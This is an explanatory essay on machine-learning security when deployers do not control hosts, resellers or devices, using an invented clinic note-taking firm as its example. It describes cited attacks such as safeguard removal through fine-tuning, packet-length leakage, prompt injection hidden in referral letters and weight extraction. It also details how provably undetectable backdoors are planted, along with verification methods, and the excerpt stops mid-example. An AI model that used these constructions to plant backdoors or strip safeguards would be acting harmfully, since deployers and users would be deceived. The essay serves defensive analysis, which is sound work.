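# Whether machine-learning systems can be secured when the deployer does not control their whole environment

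## What security means when others run part of the system

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from numbers called weights. A large language model, the kind that answers in ordinary prose, typically has billions of them. During training, the developer's computers adjust the weights over many examples until the outputs come close to what the developer wants. Inference is running the finished model on an input to get an output. Since the weights hold what the model has learned, anyone with a copy can run the model, copy it again or alter it. For that reason, *Beyond the Binary* (2026), an analysis of how developers release advanced models, treats the publication of weights as central to the debate about openness.

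*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) counts an AI product's weights as part of the model and its other pieces as part of the surrounding system. Those other pieces include the system prompt (standing instructions that the product's maker puts before each request), the filters on inputs and outputs, and any store of documents that the software searches for material to show the model.

Different companies often run different parts of a machine-learning system. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 120 studies on the security of models offered as cloud services, explains that most models reach users this way because few organisations have the processors, data and engineers a large model needs. The deployer is the organisation that offers the product to users and is responsible for it. The host is the company that runs the model on its own machines for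 the deployer. The deployer therefore makes promises to its users about machines it may never have inspected.

### Who controls what

Zhou and colleagues sort deployments by which party controls which layer of the service. With small changes, their scheme gives four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who runs inference | What the deployer controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface to a hosted model | The host | The host | Its own application, including the system prompt |
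| Private deployment | The deployer, or a host that it audits | The same party | The application, plus the machines or a right to inspect them |
| Hosted model bought through a reseller | One or more hosts | Whichever host the reseller picks | The application, plus the settings that the reseller offers |
| Model on the user's device | Every user | The device | The software and weights up to the moment of delivery |

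Private deployment, common in finance, healthcare and government, gives the deployer some control over the machines, but the training data usually still comes from someone else. When a model runs on the user's device, no host sees the prompts but every user has a copy of the weights, which is the reverse of a public interface.

In *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how the reseller's server ends the customer's encrypted connection and opens a separate one to the host. The server can therefore read the whole exchange, including any passwords in it, although customers can easily assume the reseller only passes data along. They cannot tell whether the server returned the host's exact response or a substitute.

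### A note-taking assistant for clinics

The running example is an invented firm that sells clinics an assistant for writing up consultations. A small speech model on the doctor's phone transcribes the conversation, and the transcript then goes to a large open-weight model that drafts the note. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose developer provides the complete weights, an account of the architecture and enough code to run it. The firm has fine-tuned its copy by training it further on its own examples, so it now has weights worth protecting. It has placed them with several hosts and pays a reseller to send each request to one of those hosts.

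The firm does not control:

- the phones, with their operating systems and other apps, or the copy of the speech model on each of them;
- the reseller, which can read every transcript and chooses the host;
- the hosts' machines, staff, logs and other customers;
- the processors in the phones and the data centres;
- the data on which other companies trained the two original models;
- text from outside that a doctor attaches, such as a referral letter.

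Deployers lose control over where a model runs when a reseller chooses the host. According to the *provider routing* documentation of OpenRouter, a large reseller, the service by default compares hosts on price, speed and reliability, then picks one at random, favoring the better ones. If a request fails, OpenRouter sends it to another host. Customers can restrict the list of hosts or turn off these fallbacks. They can also filter hosts by quantization, the rounding of weights to fewer bits, which saves memory and may degrade some answers, though the filter's options include "unknown".

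### Secure against whom

Whether any of this makes the firm's product insecure depends on the threat model. CS 161's *Security Principles*, a textbook for a computer-security course at Berkeley, defines a threat model as a model of who the attacker is and what resources they have, and uses safes as an example. A safe rated TL-15 should resist a person with common tools for 15 minutes. One rated TXTL-60 should resist a person who also has a cutting torch and up to four ounces of explosives for an hour. A buyer can choose sensibly between the two even though neither is rated as impossible to open.

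Without such a rating, there is no way to test a claim that a system is secure, as Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*. If "secure" means that nothing bad will happen to a system, a break-in shows that the system was insecure, but no period without incident can show that it is secure, because something bad may still happen later. Herley reports using a six-letter lowercase password at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident, which does not show that the password was a good one. Mathematical proof does not solve the problem, because every proof of security starts from assumptions about what an attacker can do. No evidence could therefore show that a system is "truly secure" when no attacker is specified.

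Xie and colleagues give an example of a usable security statement. They propose a reseller protected against its own operator, who controls the machine, its databases and its network traffic. They assume that the host and the model are honest, and they exclude side channels (leaks through timing, memory access or packet sizes) and physical attacks on the processor. A clinic worried about a dishonest host can therefore see that this design does not address that risk.

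The trusted computing base is the set of components that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. In the Berkeley lecture notes *Design Patterns for Building Secure Systems*, Wagner distinguishes a trusted component, which can violate the security goal if it misbehaves, from a trustworthy one, which people have good reason to rely on. A deployer may have to trust a host without knowing whether it is trustworthy.

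As an example, Wagner compares two designs for an archive from which no official can delete an email. In the first, every desktop computer keeps its own copies, so the trusted computing base includes the mail program, the operating system and the administrators of every machine in government. In the second, a printer in a locked room prints each email on a continuous roll, and a ratchet stops the roll from turning back, so the trusted computing base is only the ratchet and the lock.

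If the goal is that nobody outside the clinic reads a consultation, the note-taking firm's trusted base is closer to that of the desktop computers. It includes the phone's operating system, the firm's app and staff, the reseller, every host that might receive the request, and the processors underneath. Much research tries to shrink that list, for instance with enclaves (hardware-isolated areas that the machine's operator cannot read) and attestation (a hardware-signed statement of which software an enclave has loaded). The trusted path in Xie and colleagues' design is 851 lines of code. Even that would contain about one to four defects by the CS 161 rule of thumb of one to five per thousand lines.

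### Four things to protect

A deployer may want to protect its users' prompts and the responses, its model's weights, the correctness of the computation, or the model's adherence to its policy (the rules about what to refuse and whose instructions to follow). Zhou and colleagues list six security goals, which include close equivalents of these four as well as availability at a bounded cost and accountability for outputs.

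Correctness needs a definition, because two honest hosts running the same weights on different chips can produce slightly different numbers. Zhou and colleagues supply one. Let M be the model that the customer contracted for and S whatever actually answers. For every request x in the agreed workload, the service must satisfy

D(S(x), M(x)) ≤ ε

where S(x) and M(x) are the probability distributions over complete responses, D is a measure of distance that the contract fixes, and ε is an allowance for harmless numerical differences. They add a condition on billing: the charge must follow from the published prices and the number of tokens (word fragments) that the service really processed. A customer who sees only individual outputs cannot detect a breach of either condition.

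Success on one of the four says little about the others:

- *Prompts without correctness.* Xie and colleagues' design stops the reseller's operator from reading or changing a request. If the host behind it quietly runs a cheaper model, the design delivers that model's answer intact.
- *Weights without prompts.* A company can keep its weights on its own servers and still leak conversations. Weiss and colleagues, whose attack the survey recounts, found that assistants sent each token in a separate encrypted packet, so that packet lengths revealed token lengths. From these alone they reconstructed 29% of the responses and inferred the topic of 55%.
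- *Correctness without policy.* Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to remove the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, with ten examples and less than $0.20. They also found that fine-tuning on harmless data weakens safeguards, which should concern the note-taking firm. A host that runs the resulting weights without a single error reproduces the weakness exactly.
- *Policy without weights.* Carlini and colleagues recovered one layer of OpenAI production models for under $20, using the probabilities that the interface returned with each answer. The method does not depend on getting the model to break a rule, so perfect refusals would not have stopped it.

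### Where attackers get in

Zhou and colleagues draw five boundaries between parties that have reason to distrust each other, and define six classes of attacker by which boundaries each class crosses. All five boundaries apply to the clinic's transcript.

The outermost boundary lies between callers and the interface. An ordinary user can send queries, and a customer with access to fine-tuning can upload training data that changes the model. Someone watching the encrypted traffic sees only the size and timing of packets, but Weiss and colleagues were able to infer some of an AI assistant's responses from such traffic. Another boundary separates the host's customers from one another. They share machines and often stored intermediate results, so one customer may be able to infer another's prompts from how quickly an answer comes back.

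The prompt contains a boundary between the firm's instructions, the doctor's request and text from third parties. An attacker who writes a referral letter can hide instructions in it. Nothing in current models enforces this boundary, because all three kinds of text arrive as tokens in one sequence. Another boundary lies between customer and provider. Here the attacker is the host or the reseller, who can see all prompts and outputs, substitute a different model or misreport usage. The last boundary is the supply chain, where an attacker can tamper with training data, published weights or the software that loads them.

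The survey is about services, so it fits the speech model on the phone less well. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) covers models that run on a user's own machine and attackers who have not taken over the operating system. One such attacker is an ordinary program under the same user account, such as a browser extension, which may find prompts left in memory or storage. Another supplies a malformed model file. The same-account attacker is mostly a problem on desktop computers, since phones, according to CS 161, confine each app so that it typically cannot reach other apps' data.

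A defence at one boundary can fail when it is combined with a defence at another. A developer can train a model with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what the outputs reveal about any single training record. Zhou and colleagues cite work in which that limit held for the model alone but not for the complete system, because an output filter revealed which records were in the training data. They conclude that anyone making a claim of assurance must state which layers it covers and which boundaries it assumes.

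### Four grades of assurance

A claim also needs to state what kind of support it has.

The strongest kind of security claim is a proof under a stated assumption. Herley mentions Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which lets two parties agree on a secret over an open line. Its proof assumes that a certain calculation is too hard to carry out. Even when a proof is correct, the system can fail if an attacker does something the assumptions left out. Murray and colleagues proved that seL4, a small operating-system kernel, lets information flow only as its policy permits. Five years later, researchers discovered Spectre, a side channel in processors that violates the proven property.

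Some limits on defence can also be proved. Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has built on Gödel's incompleteness theorems to prove a result about the rules that govern an AI system's behaviour. Quality Digest reports that the result implies some prompt will always lead the system to disregard those rules. Narrower guarantees remain possible. For example, Erase-and-Check, a method covered in Zhou and colleagues' survey, is certified to catch harmful prompts with an adversarial ending up to a given length.

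The next grade is enforcement by hardware. The guarantee depends on the processor's design and on its manufacturer, who holds the keys behind the attestation. Even when both are sound, attestation "proves code identity, not benignity", as Xie and colleagues put it. The clinic can verify which program is running, but someone still has to read that program and decide whether it is harmless.

Statistical tests support a claim without settling it, and careful researchers word their results accordingly. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined resellers that do not document where they send requests, comparing their outputs with the known "fingerprints" of particular models. It reports evidence "consistent with model substitution" only where the fingerprint matches a specific other model, and it limits its findings on identity to the 24 endpoints that the researchers audited directly. Attack success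 rates are evidence of the same kind, because they cover only the attacks that somebody tried.

For most of the things it does not control, the note-taking firm is left with contractual promises. A customer cannot set up cryptographic or hardware protection against a host without the host's cooperation, as the survey's count of defences confirms. Contracts can cover matters that are hard to observe, such as whether a host deletes its logs, but a breach may leave no trace that the customer could find. The promises also depend on one another, since the clinic relies on the firm's word, the firm relies on the reseller's, and the reseller relies on its own understanding of each host's terms. OpenRouter labels hosts by their data policies but describes the labels as its "best knowledge", not a definitive source. Its setting that excludes hosts which train on prompts does not affect OpenRouter's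 own policies. Even a request for zero data retention, a host's promise not to store prompts and responses after processing, can go to a host that keeps them to prevent abuse, unless the customer has changed a further setting.

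## What theory proves about hiding programs and detecting backdoors

Two of the note-taking firm's problems have exact mathematical versions. The firm puts a copy of its speech model on every doctor's phone and wants the people who hold those copies to learn nothing from them except the transcripts. It also relies on two models that other companies trained and wants to know whether anyone hid something in them. Cryptographers have proved results about both problems, mostly showing limits on what a defender can achieve.

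### Hiding a program's code

Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it does the same job but nobody can make sense of its code. Programmers did this informally for years without an agreed test of success. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues supplied one, the virtual black box, in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2010; full version of work first presented in 2001). An obfuscated program passes if people who have its code can learn no more from it than they could by querying the program without seeing the code.

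An obfuscator O turns a program P into a new program O(P), which must compute the same function and be at most polynomially longer and slower. The security condition compares two parties. The attacker A holds the code of O(P). The simulator S can only send queries to P. For every efficient A there must be an efficient S such that

|Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[S with queries to P = 1]| ≤ μ(|P|)

where |P| is the length of the program and μ is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. The attacker's output here is a single yes or no. This is a very weak demand on the obfuscator, which makes the impossibility proof stronger, because a method that cannot hide one bit cannot hide more.

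The proof uses a pair of programs built from two secret random strings, a and b, each k bits long:

- C outputs b if its input is a, and outputs k zeros for any other input.
- D takes the code of another program as its input, runs that program on a, and outputs 1 if the result is b and 0 if it is not.

An attacker who holds obfuscated versions of both programs can feed the code of C to D, and D will output 1 however scrambled the two are. If the attacker instead feeds D the code of Z, a program that outputs zeros for every input, D will output 0 unless b is all zeros, which has probability 2⁻ᵏ. Anyone who has the code can therefore tell C from Z almost every time.

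Someone who can only send queries cannot tell the difference, because they would have to query C on a, or send D a program that outputs b on input a. Either requires guessing a k-bit secret, and with k = 128 a guess succeeds about once in 3 × 10³⁸ tries. Barak and colleagues attribute the gap to code being a short description of a function, which people can give to another program as input, while query access provides no such description.

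Programs C and D can be combined into one program with an extra input bit that selects which of them runs. An attacker can still split the combined program and run one half on the other, so no general obfuscator exists even for single programs.

The proof is harder for circuits because they accept inputs of one fixed length, and the obfuscated C may be too long to fit into D. Barak and colleagues replace D with a program that outputs the encrypted bits of a and performs logical operations on encrypted bits. The attacker can then evaluate C gate by gate under encryption and submit the encrypted result for checking. This version of the proof assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, exist. But an efficient obfuscator would provide one-way functions, so the proof that efficient circuit obfuscators do not exist needs no unproved assumption.

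If one-way functions exist, there are programs whose complete source code an attacker can reconstruct from any program that behaves the same way. This is true even if the obfuscator has unlimited time or produces programs that occasionally give a wrong answer.

### What the obfuscation theorem leaves open

Programs C and D are unlike commercial software, and Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived". They prove that no single method works for every program. This leaves open whether a method could work for some useful class of programs, or for the firm's speech model.

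Under widely believed assumptions, such as the difficulty of factoring large numbers, the theorem's counterexample can be built as a threshold circuit of constant depth. Each gate in such a circuit adds up its inputs and compares the total with a cut-off, much as the units of a shallow neural network do. The firm therefore cannot argue that neural networks are too simple for the theorem to apply.

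Barak and colleagues also proposed weaker goals, including indistinguishability obfuscation. When two programs have the same size and compute the same function, nobody should be able to tell efficiently which of them an obfuscated version came from. Cryptographers believe that this is achievable, but Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, describe the known constructions as far from practical. Indistinguishability obfuscation would also give the firm less protection than it wants, because if every program of that size with the same behaviour reveals something valuable, the obfuscated one may reveal it too.

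Even a virtual black box would not keep a model's function secret from people who can query it. Barak and colleagues point out that a function is trivial to obfuscate if an attacker can reconstruct it exactly from queries, because the obfuscator can publish the program the attacker would have built. This protects nothing, but it satisfies the definition, which only forbids leaks beyond what queries already reveal. Queries can reveal a lot. Carlini and colleagues, for example, recovered a layer of OpenAI's models using only answers from the public interface. A doctor's phone answers as many queries as its holder makes, so even with perfect obfuscation, a patient holder could still copy the speech model's behaviour.

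### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a chosen trigger is present. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company returns an accurate model, then secretly charges applicants to learn how to alter the last few digits of the amount they request so that the model approves the loan. The bank can measure the model's accuracy on its own records, but those records almost certainly contain no altered applications.

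To define "undetectable", Goldwasser and colleagues compare two training procedures. Train is the honest algorithm that the client asked for, and it returns a model h. Backdoor returns a model h′ together with a secret key, and whoever has the key can turn an input into a nearby one that gets a different answer. The backdoor is undetectable with respect to Train if, for every efficient test T,

|Pr[T(h) = 1] − Pr[T(h′) = 1]|

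is negligible. Under black-box undetectability, T may only query the model. Under white-box undetectability, T receives the full description, including every weight.

This is narrower than the everyday meaning of the word. The definition covers only efficient tests, so a tester with unlimited computing power might succeed. It is relative to one training algorithm. It describes what happens as a security parameter grows and gives no figure for a network of a particular size. It concerns only examination of the model, so a client might still catch the trainer by other means, such as an informer.

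**The signature backdoor.** A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a private key can produce for a given message, although anyone with the matching public key can check it. The malicious trainer treats part of every input as a message w, one bit y as the answer the attacker wants, and another part σ as a signature. The new model is

h′(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature on (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

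With signatures n bits long, the attacker can get either answer by changing at most n + 1 bits of an input. A tester who sends queries would have to forge a signature to see anything unusual. The construction works for any model and assumes only that one-way functions exist, which is about the weakest assumption in cryptography. Seeing many triggered inputs does not help an outsider make a new one. Further training may not remove the backdoor either, since Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rewrite any network, with one extra layer, so that ordinary gradient-based training leaves it unchanged.

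The weakness of this backdoor is that its signature check sits in the weights. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues note in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) that an inspector can easily find the check there, but still could not produce an input that triggers the backdoor. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) reports a working version for image classifiers, whose main drawback is that checking signatures takes considerable computation.

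**The Fourier-feature backdoor.** The other main construction survives inspection of the weights, but it covers a much simpler kind of model. Random Fourier Features is a method that trains a network with one hidden layer:

h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ))

Here ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the inner product of the input with a vector gᵢ. An honest trainer draws the numbers in each gᵢ at random from a bell curve, then trains only the output weights wᵢ.

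The malicious trainer picks a secret vector s and draws each gᵢ so that ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ is very close to a whole number plus one half. To use the backdoor, the attacker adds s to an input. This shifts every cosine by half a turn, and since cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), every term in the sum changes sign and the answer flips. The trainer tampers only with the random numbers and runs the honest algorithm on the agreed data.

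A tester must therefore distinguish the doctored vectors from ordinary random ones, a task known as continuous learning with errors. The doctored vectors' values bunch into evenly spaced bands along the direction of s, so cryptographers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes". The vectors look ordinary in every other direction, and in high dimensions the tester does not know which direction to check. Bruna and colleagues proved that solving this task would give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding short vectors in lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Goldwasser and colleagues assume that no such algorithm exists. Vafa and colleagues later showed that the task is hard if ordinary learning with errors, a standard problem in cryptography, is hard.

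Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, asked whether the attack needs specialist cryptographic tools. They built it with two ordinary Python numerical libraries, which shows that an attacker could do it with modest skills. Their statistical tests found no evidence of a difference between backdoored and clean models, but this adds less to the case for undetectability, which requires that no efficient test can tell them apart. Most of their results also come from a sampler that only approximates the distribution in the proof.

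The Fourier-feature backdoor has two weaknesses. Anyone who has both the original and triggered versions of an input can subtract one from the other to recover the key. Bogdanov and colleagues add that people without the key can efficiently find even stronger manipulated inputs, so the backdoor gives its owner no special power even though it stays hidden.

Goldwasser and colleagues also backdoor a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. The trainer makes the random weights vary slightly more along a secret direction that involves only a few of the inputs. Detecting that extra variation is a problem called sparse PCA, which is hard if the planted clique problem is hard. The planted clique problem is to tell a random network of links from one where every pair of nodes in a small group has secretly been linked.

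### Extensions to larger networks

Models with one hidden layer and random weights are very different from the ones companies sell. Four lines of work have tried to address models closer to commercial ones, but each involves a trade-off.

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, put a backdoor in an already trained image classifier by adding a faint, sparse signal to its last layers and covering it with random noise. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, the trigger worked 93.5% to 99.6% of the time, depending on the network. Accuracy on normal pictures fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points across their experiments. Three published detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, where random guessing scores 0.

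Choudhary and colleagues prove that detecting the backdoor is at least as hard as sparse PCA, but they compare the backdoored model with a clean model to which they have added the same noise. Eggen and colleagues object that training would not naturally produce such a model. Choudhary and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that a sound detector must not reject a harmless model, and the noisy one is harmless. Both points seem right. The proof rules out a test that separates backdoored models from harmless ones, but a buyer willing to turn away some harmless models could still refuse any whose weights look noisy.

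Eggen and colleagues avoid adding noise by amplifying directions that a trained network already uses to separate its classes. Their attack worked on two common image architectures and withstood the defences they tried, except when a defence ruined the model. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the attack is undetectable.

Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger result about a different kind of backdoor. The network can be deep, but its first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers to m. The later layers must neither stretch nor shrink distances too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. The trainer picks a secret vector z of plus and minus ones, then draws each row of the matrix so that its product with z is almost zero. Adding z to an input therefore changes the input a lot but the output very little. This lets the trainer create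 pairs of quite different inputs that produce nearly the same output, and under standard assumptions nobody else can do this efficiently.

Even a tester with unlimited computing power could hardly tell the backdoored weights from clean ones here, because the two have nearly the same distribution. The tester's advantage is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. If the first layer compresses its input a hundredfold, m/n is 1/100 and the expression equals 0.1, which is small but well above what cryptographers call negligible.

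The proof by Kalavasis and colleagues covers general neural networks and language models, but it relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which is impractical. In addition, Bogdanov and colleagues point out that the proof requires even honest models to contain obfuscated circuits, and real models don't contain such circuits.

| Construction | Models covered | What the tester may use | Support for undetectability |
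|---|---|---|---|
| Signature backdoor, Goldwasser and colleagues | Any | Queries | Proof from one-way functions |
| Fourier-feature backdoor, same paper | One hidden layer of random cosine units | All weights and training data | Proof from lattice problems |
| ReLU backdoor, same paper | One hidden layer of random ReLU units | All weights and training data | Proof from planted clique |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Trained image classifiers | All weights | Proof from sparse PCA, against a noisy reference model |
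| Eggen and colleagues | Trained image classifiers | All weights | Conjecture |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | All weights and unlimited computing | Proof without a hardness assumption |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Networks and language models containing obfuscated circuits | All weights | Proof from indistinguishability obfuscation |

For the firm, its access to a model matters more than the model's size. If a host keeps the weights and answers queries, the signature construction applies, and no feasible amount of testing can rule out a backdoor. The firm's drafting model is open-weight, so the firm can at least inspect the weights. Nobody has proved whether a practical language model can carry a backdoor that such inspection would miss, and failing to find one is only weak evidence that the model has none.

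### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. The cryptographer Or Zamir, who helped develop the 2022 constructions, compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them.

Some obvious ways of removing or neutralising a backdoor are unreliable. Choudhary and colleagues found that further training on clean data weakened their backdoor in some configurations but not in others. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) analysed another method, averaging the model's answers over many slightly altered copies of the input. This works if the alterations are larger than the attacker's trigger. But an attacker who knows the size of the alterations can choose a larger trigger, and even larger alterations reduce accuracy.

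*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) presents defenses with proofs, using an idea from the 1980s. Suppose a program P should add and subtract numbers modulo n but gives wrong results on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user can choose a random number u, use P to compute x + u and y − u, and then use P to add the two results. Each of the three calls has about a 15% chance of error, so the final result is right more than half the time. Repeating this with fresh values of u and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely. The user never needs to know which inputs P gets wrong.

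For machine learning, the simplest case is a task whose correct answers are close to a linear function of n input numbers. The attacker has chosen an input x\* on which the model misbehaves. The defender draws two random points on a straight line with x\*, queries the model at both, and extrapolates linearly from the two answers to estimate the answer at x\*. Each point, taken alone, is uniformly distributed over all possible inputs. The model is accurate on most inputs, so both answers are probably good, and the attacker cannot target points that the defender has not yet chosen. The defender repeats the procedure and takes the median of the estimates.

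The number of queries does not depend on n, whereas learning the function from scratch would take at least on the order of n examples. However, small errors in the model can grow by a factor proportional to n. The 2024 paper has similar results for polynomials and for a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees.

These proofs assume nothing about the model except good average accuracy, which the defender can check on a modest random sample. They also require the task's correct answers to have the right mathematical form and its inputs to follow a distribution that the defender knows. Some assumption like this is necessary, because the paper also shows that secure removal cannot work for every distribution. Drafting a clinical note is not close to any function on the list, so the firm cannot use these methods on its language model.

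### Rebuilding a program to check it

If the firm can neither find nor remove a backdoor, it might try to rebuild the model and compare the result with the original. Programmers have faced the same problem with compilers, which turn readable source code into code that a machine can run.

In a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson described a compiler that adds a secret password whenever it compiles a computer's login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would see this, so the compiler also recognises its own source and inserts both tricks into the new compiler when it compiles it. The attacker can then delete the malicious lines from the source. Every later compiler built with the corrupted one will still be corrupted, but reading the source code of the compiler and the login program will not reveal the backdoor.

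*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) answers the trusting-trust attack with a test of whether a suspect compiler, supposedly built from its own source, corresponds to that source. The checker compiles the source with a second, unrelated compiler. The result should behave like the suspect compiler but contain different machine code, because a different compiler produced it. The checker then uses this result to compile the same source again. If nothing has been tampered with, the final output matches the suspect compiler bit for bit. A mismatch needs an explanation. A match shows that the suspect corresponds to its source, provided that compilation is repeatable and the second compiler does not contain the same backdoor, but someone still has to read the source to check that it is safe.

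The equivalent check on a trained model would treat the data and training code as the source and the weights as the compiled program. The firm would need the training data, which it does not have, and enough computing power to repeat the training. The repeated training would also have to produce identical weights, despite the small differences between chips.

Randomness is a deeper obstacle to checking a model by retraining it. In the Fourier-feature backdoor, the trainer follows the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. If the checker reuses those numbers, the retrained model will match exactly, backdoor included. If the checker draws new ones, the weights will differ even when the trainer was honest, so comparing them can't show whether the trainer tampered.

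Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) suggest ways around this. The client could supply the random numbers, the trainer could prove that they were drawn properly, or several servers could generate them jointly, as long as at least one is honest. The trainer would also have to prove that the training followed the agreed procedure, which takes considerably more computation than the training itself. All this assumes that the client can specify the procedure, which a client who is paying for the trainer's expertise usually cannot do.

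Even if a rebuilt model matched the original exactly, the training data would still need checking, because an exact rebuild from poisoned data reproduces the effects of the poisoning. A programmer can check a compiler's source code by reading it, but nobody can read all the data that goes into a large language model.

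## Cryptographic methods that do not require trust in the host

Even if the note-taking firm accepts its drafting model as it is, it still depends on hosts to run the model and keep the transcripts private. Cryptography offers a separate method for each problem. Proofs let the firm check a host's work, and encrypted computation lets a host process text it cannot read. Proofs now take little enough computation for occasional use on large models, but generating text under encryption is still extremely slow.

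### Checking a product without repeating it

Language models spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices. Suppose a host receives matrices A and B and returns C, claiming that C = AB. In Freivalds' check, the checker picks a random column of numbers r, computes Br, multiplies the result by A, and compares the outcome with Cr. For n × n matrices, this takes about 3n² multiplications, while recomputing AB by the usual method takes about n³. For n = 5,120, a typical width for a model with 32 billion parameters, the check takes about 1,700 times fewer multiplications.

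Here is an example with one wrong entry, where semicolons separate the rows:

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], C = [19 22; 43 51]

The last entry of C should be 50. If r = (1, 1), then Br = (11, 15) and A(Br) = (41, 93), but Cr = (41, 94), so the check catches the error. If r = (1, 0), both sides equal (19, 43) and the error goes undetected, because r multiplies the incorrect entry by zero. A checker who picks each entry of r as 0 or 1 by tossing a coin will catch this error half the time.

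To get the general bound, let D = AB − C, so that A(Br) − Cr = Dr. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry d in some row i and column j. Entry i of Dr is then d·rⱼ plus terms that do not involve rⱼ. Whatever those terms add up to, at most one value of rⱼ can cancel them. If the checker draws rⱼ from q equally likely values, one trial misses the error with probability at most 1/q, and k independent trials all miss it with probability at most

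(1/q)ᵏ

Twenty trials bring this probability below one in a million when q = 2, and a single trial is enough for most purposes when q is around two billion. The bound holds however much computing power the host has, as long as the host cannot predict r.

*Slalom* (2018) applied Freivalds' check to the layers of neural networks, using a small enclave to check the work of a faster, untrusted processor. The method works well when the host multiplies many inputs by the same weights at once, as it does when processing a prompt. It saves no computation when the model generates text. Each new token then requires multiplying a matrix by a single vector, and Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Maverick* that the check takes as much computation as this multiplication.

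They avoid this problem by checking a few random entries of the result. This would be a weak test on its own, because checking 100 entries out of 5,000 would miss a single wrong one 98% of the time. So they first apply an error-correcting code, which turns the result into a longer vector, and one wrong entry in the result alters many entries of that vector. If every error altered at least a fifth of the longer vector, a check of 100 random entries would miss it about twice in ten billion tries.

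The client does all the computation except the matrix products, so it has comparatively little work to do. A laptop without a graphics card received verified text at 7 to 15 tokens per second from Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter Meta model that happens to share the system's name. The laptop could not have run the model itself. The server does almost no extra work, but it sees the prompt, and the client must be allowed to know the weights, which is true of the note-taking firm but not of its customers.

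### A proof of inference, step by step

A clinic that wanted to check the firm's host would need a method that keeps the weights secret. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that a particular set of weights produced a given reply from a given prompt. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes most of the method in detail for models with about 32 billion parameters, but omits the part that hides the weights.

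The host first commits to the weights. It computes a hash (a short fingerprint that nobody can feasibly match with different data) of each block of weights, then hashes those hashes together until only one remains. After publishing that last hash, the host cannot change a weight without being found out. For an open-weight model, anyone can recompute the hash from the published files. The verifier in *NanoZK* (2026), a system that proves each layer separately, first compares the commitment with the model the host announced.

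The network then has to use exact arithmetic. Ordinary inference uses floating-point numbers, whose rounding depends on the order of operations, so honest runs can differ slightly. Solberg instead defines a whole-number version of the model, with weights from −127 to 127 and a fixed rule for every rounding step. The proof works in a finite field, here the whole numbers modulo a prime p of about 2.1 billion, where 5 and p + 5 count as the same number. A dishonest host could exploit this, so every quantity needs a proven limit. For instance, the sums in the linear layers have at most 2¹⁵ terms of size 127² or less, which keeps them below 2²⁹, well under p.

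Some steps are neither sums nor products, such as the exponential function that models use to decide which earlier tokens matter. For these the system has lookup tables that list the right output for each permitted input. The host must show that every input-output pair it used is in the table. If a₁ to a_N are the pairs it used, each packed into a single number, and m(v) counts the uses of table entry v, then

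Σ 1/(Z − aᵢ) = Σ m(v)/(Z − v)

and the verifier tests this at a random Z. Say the table contains 3, 4 and 5, and the host used 3, 3 and 5. Both sides come to 2/(Z − 3) + 1/(Z − 5). If the host had also used 7, the left side would contain 1/(Z − 7), which no choice of counts on the right can reproduce.

The one loophole is that a false entry used p times goes undetected, because its terms add up to p/(Z − a), which is zero in this field. A sequence of 16,384 tokens needs about 7 × 10¹¹ lookups, hundreds of times more than p, so Solberg splits them into groups of fewer than p.

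The proof relies on the sumcheck protocol, which verifies a long sum without adding it up. Suppose the host claims that g(x, y) = 2x + 3xy totals 7 over the four cases in which x and y are each 0 or 1, with all arithmetic modulo 101.

1. The host adds over y only and sends s(x) = 7x. The verifier checks that s(0) + s(1) = 7.
2. The verifier picks a random value, say x = 5. The host must now show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = s(5) = 35.
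3. The host sends t(y) = 10 + 15y. The verifier checks that t(0) + t(1) = 35.
4. The verifier picks y = 4, works out g(5, 4) = 70 on its own, and confirms that t(4) is also 70.

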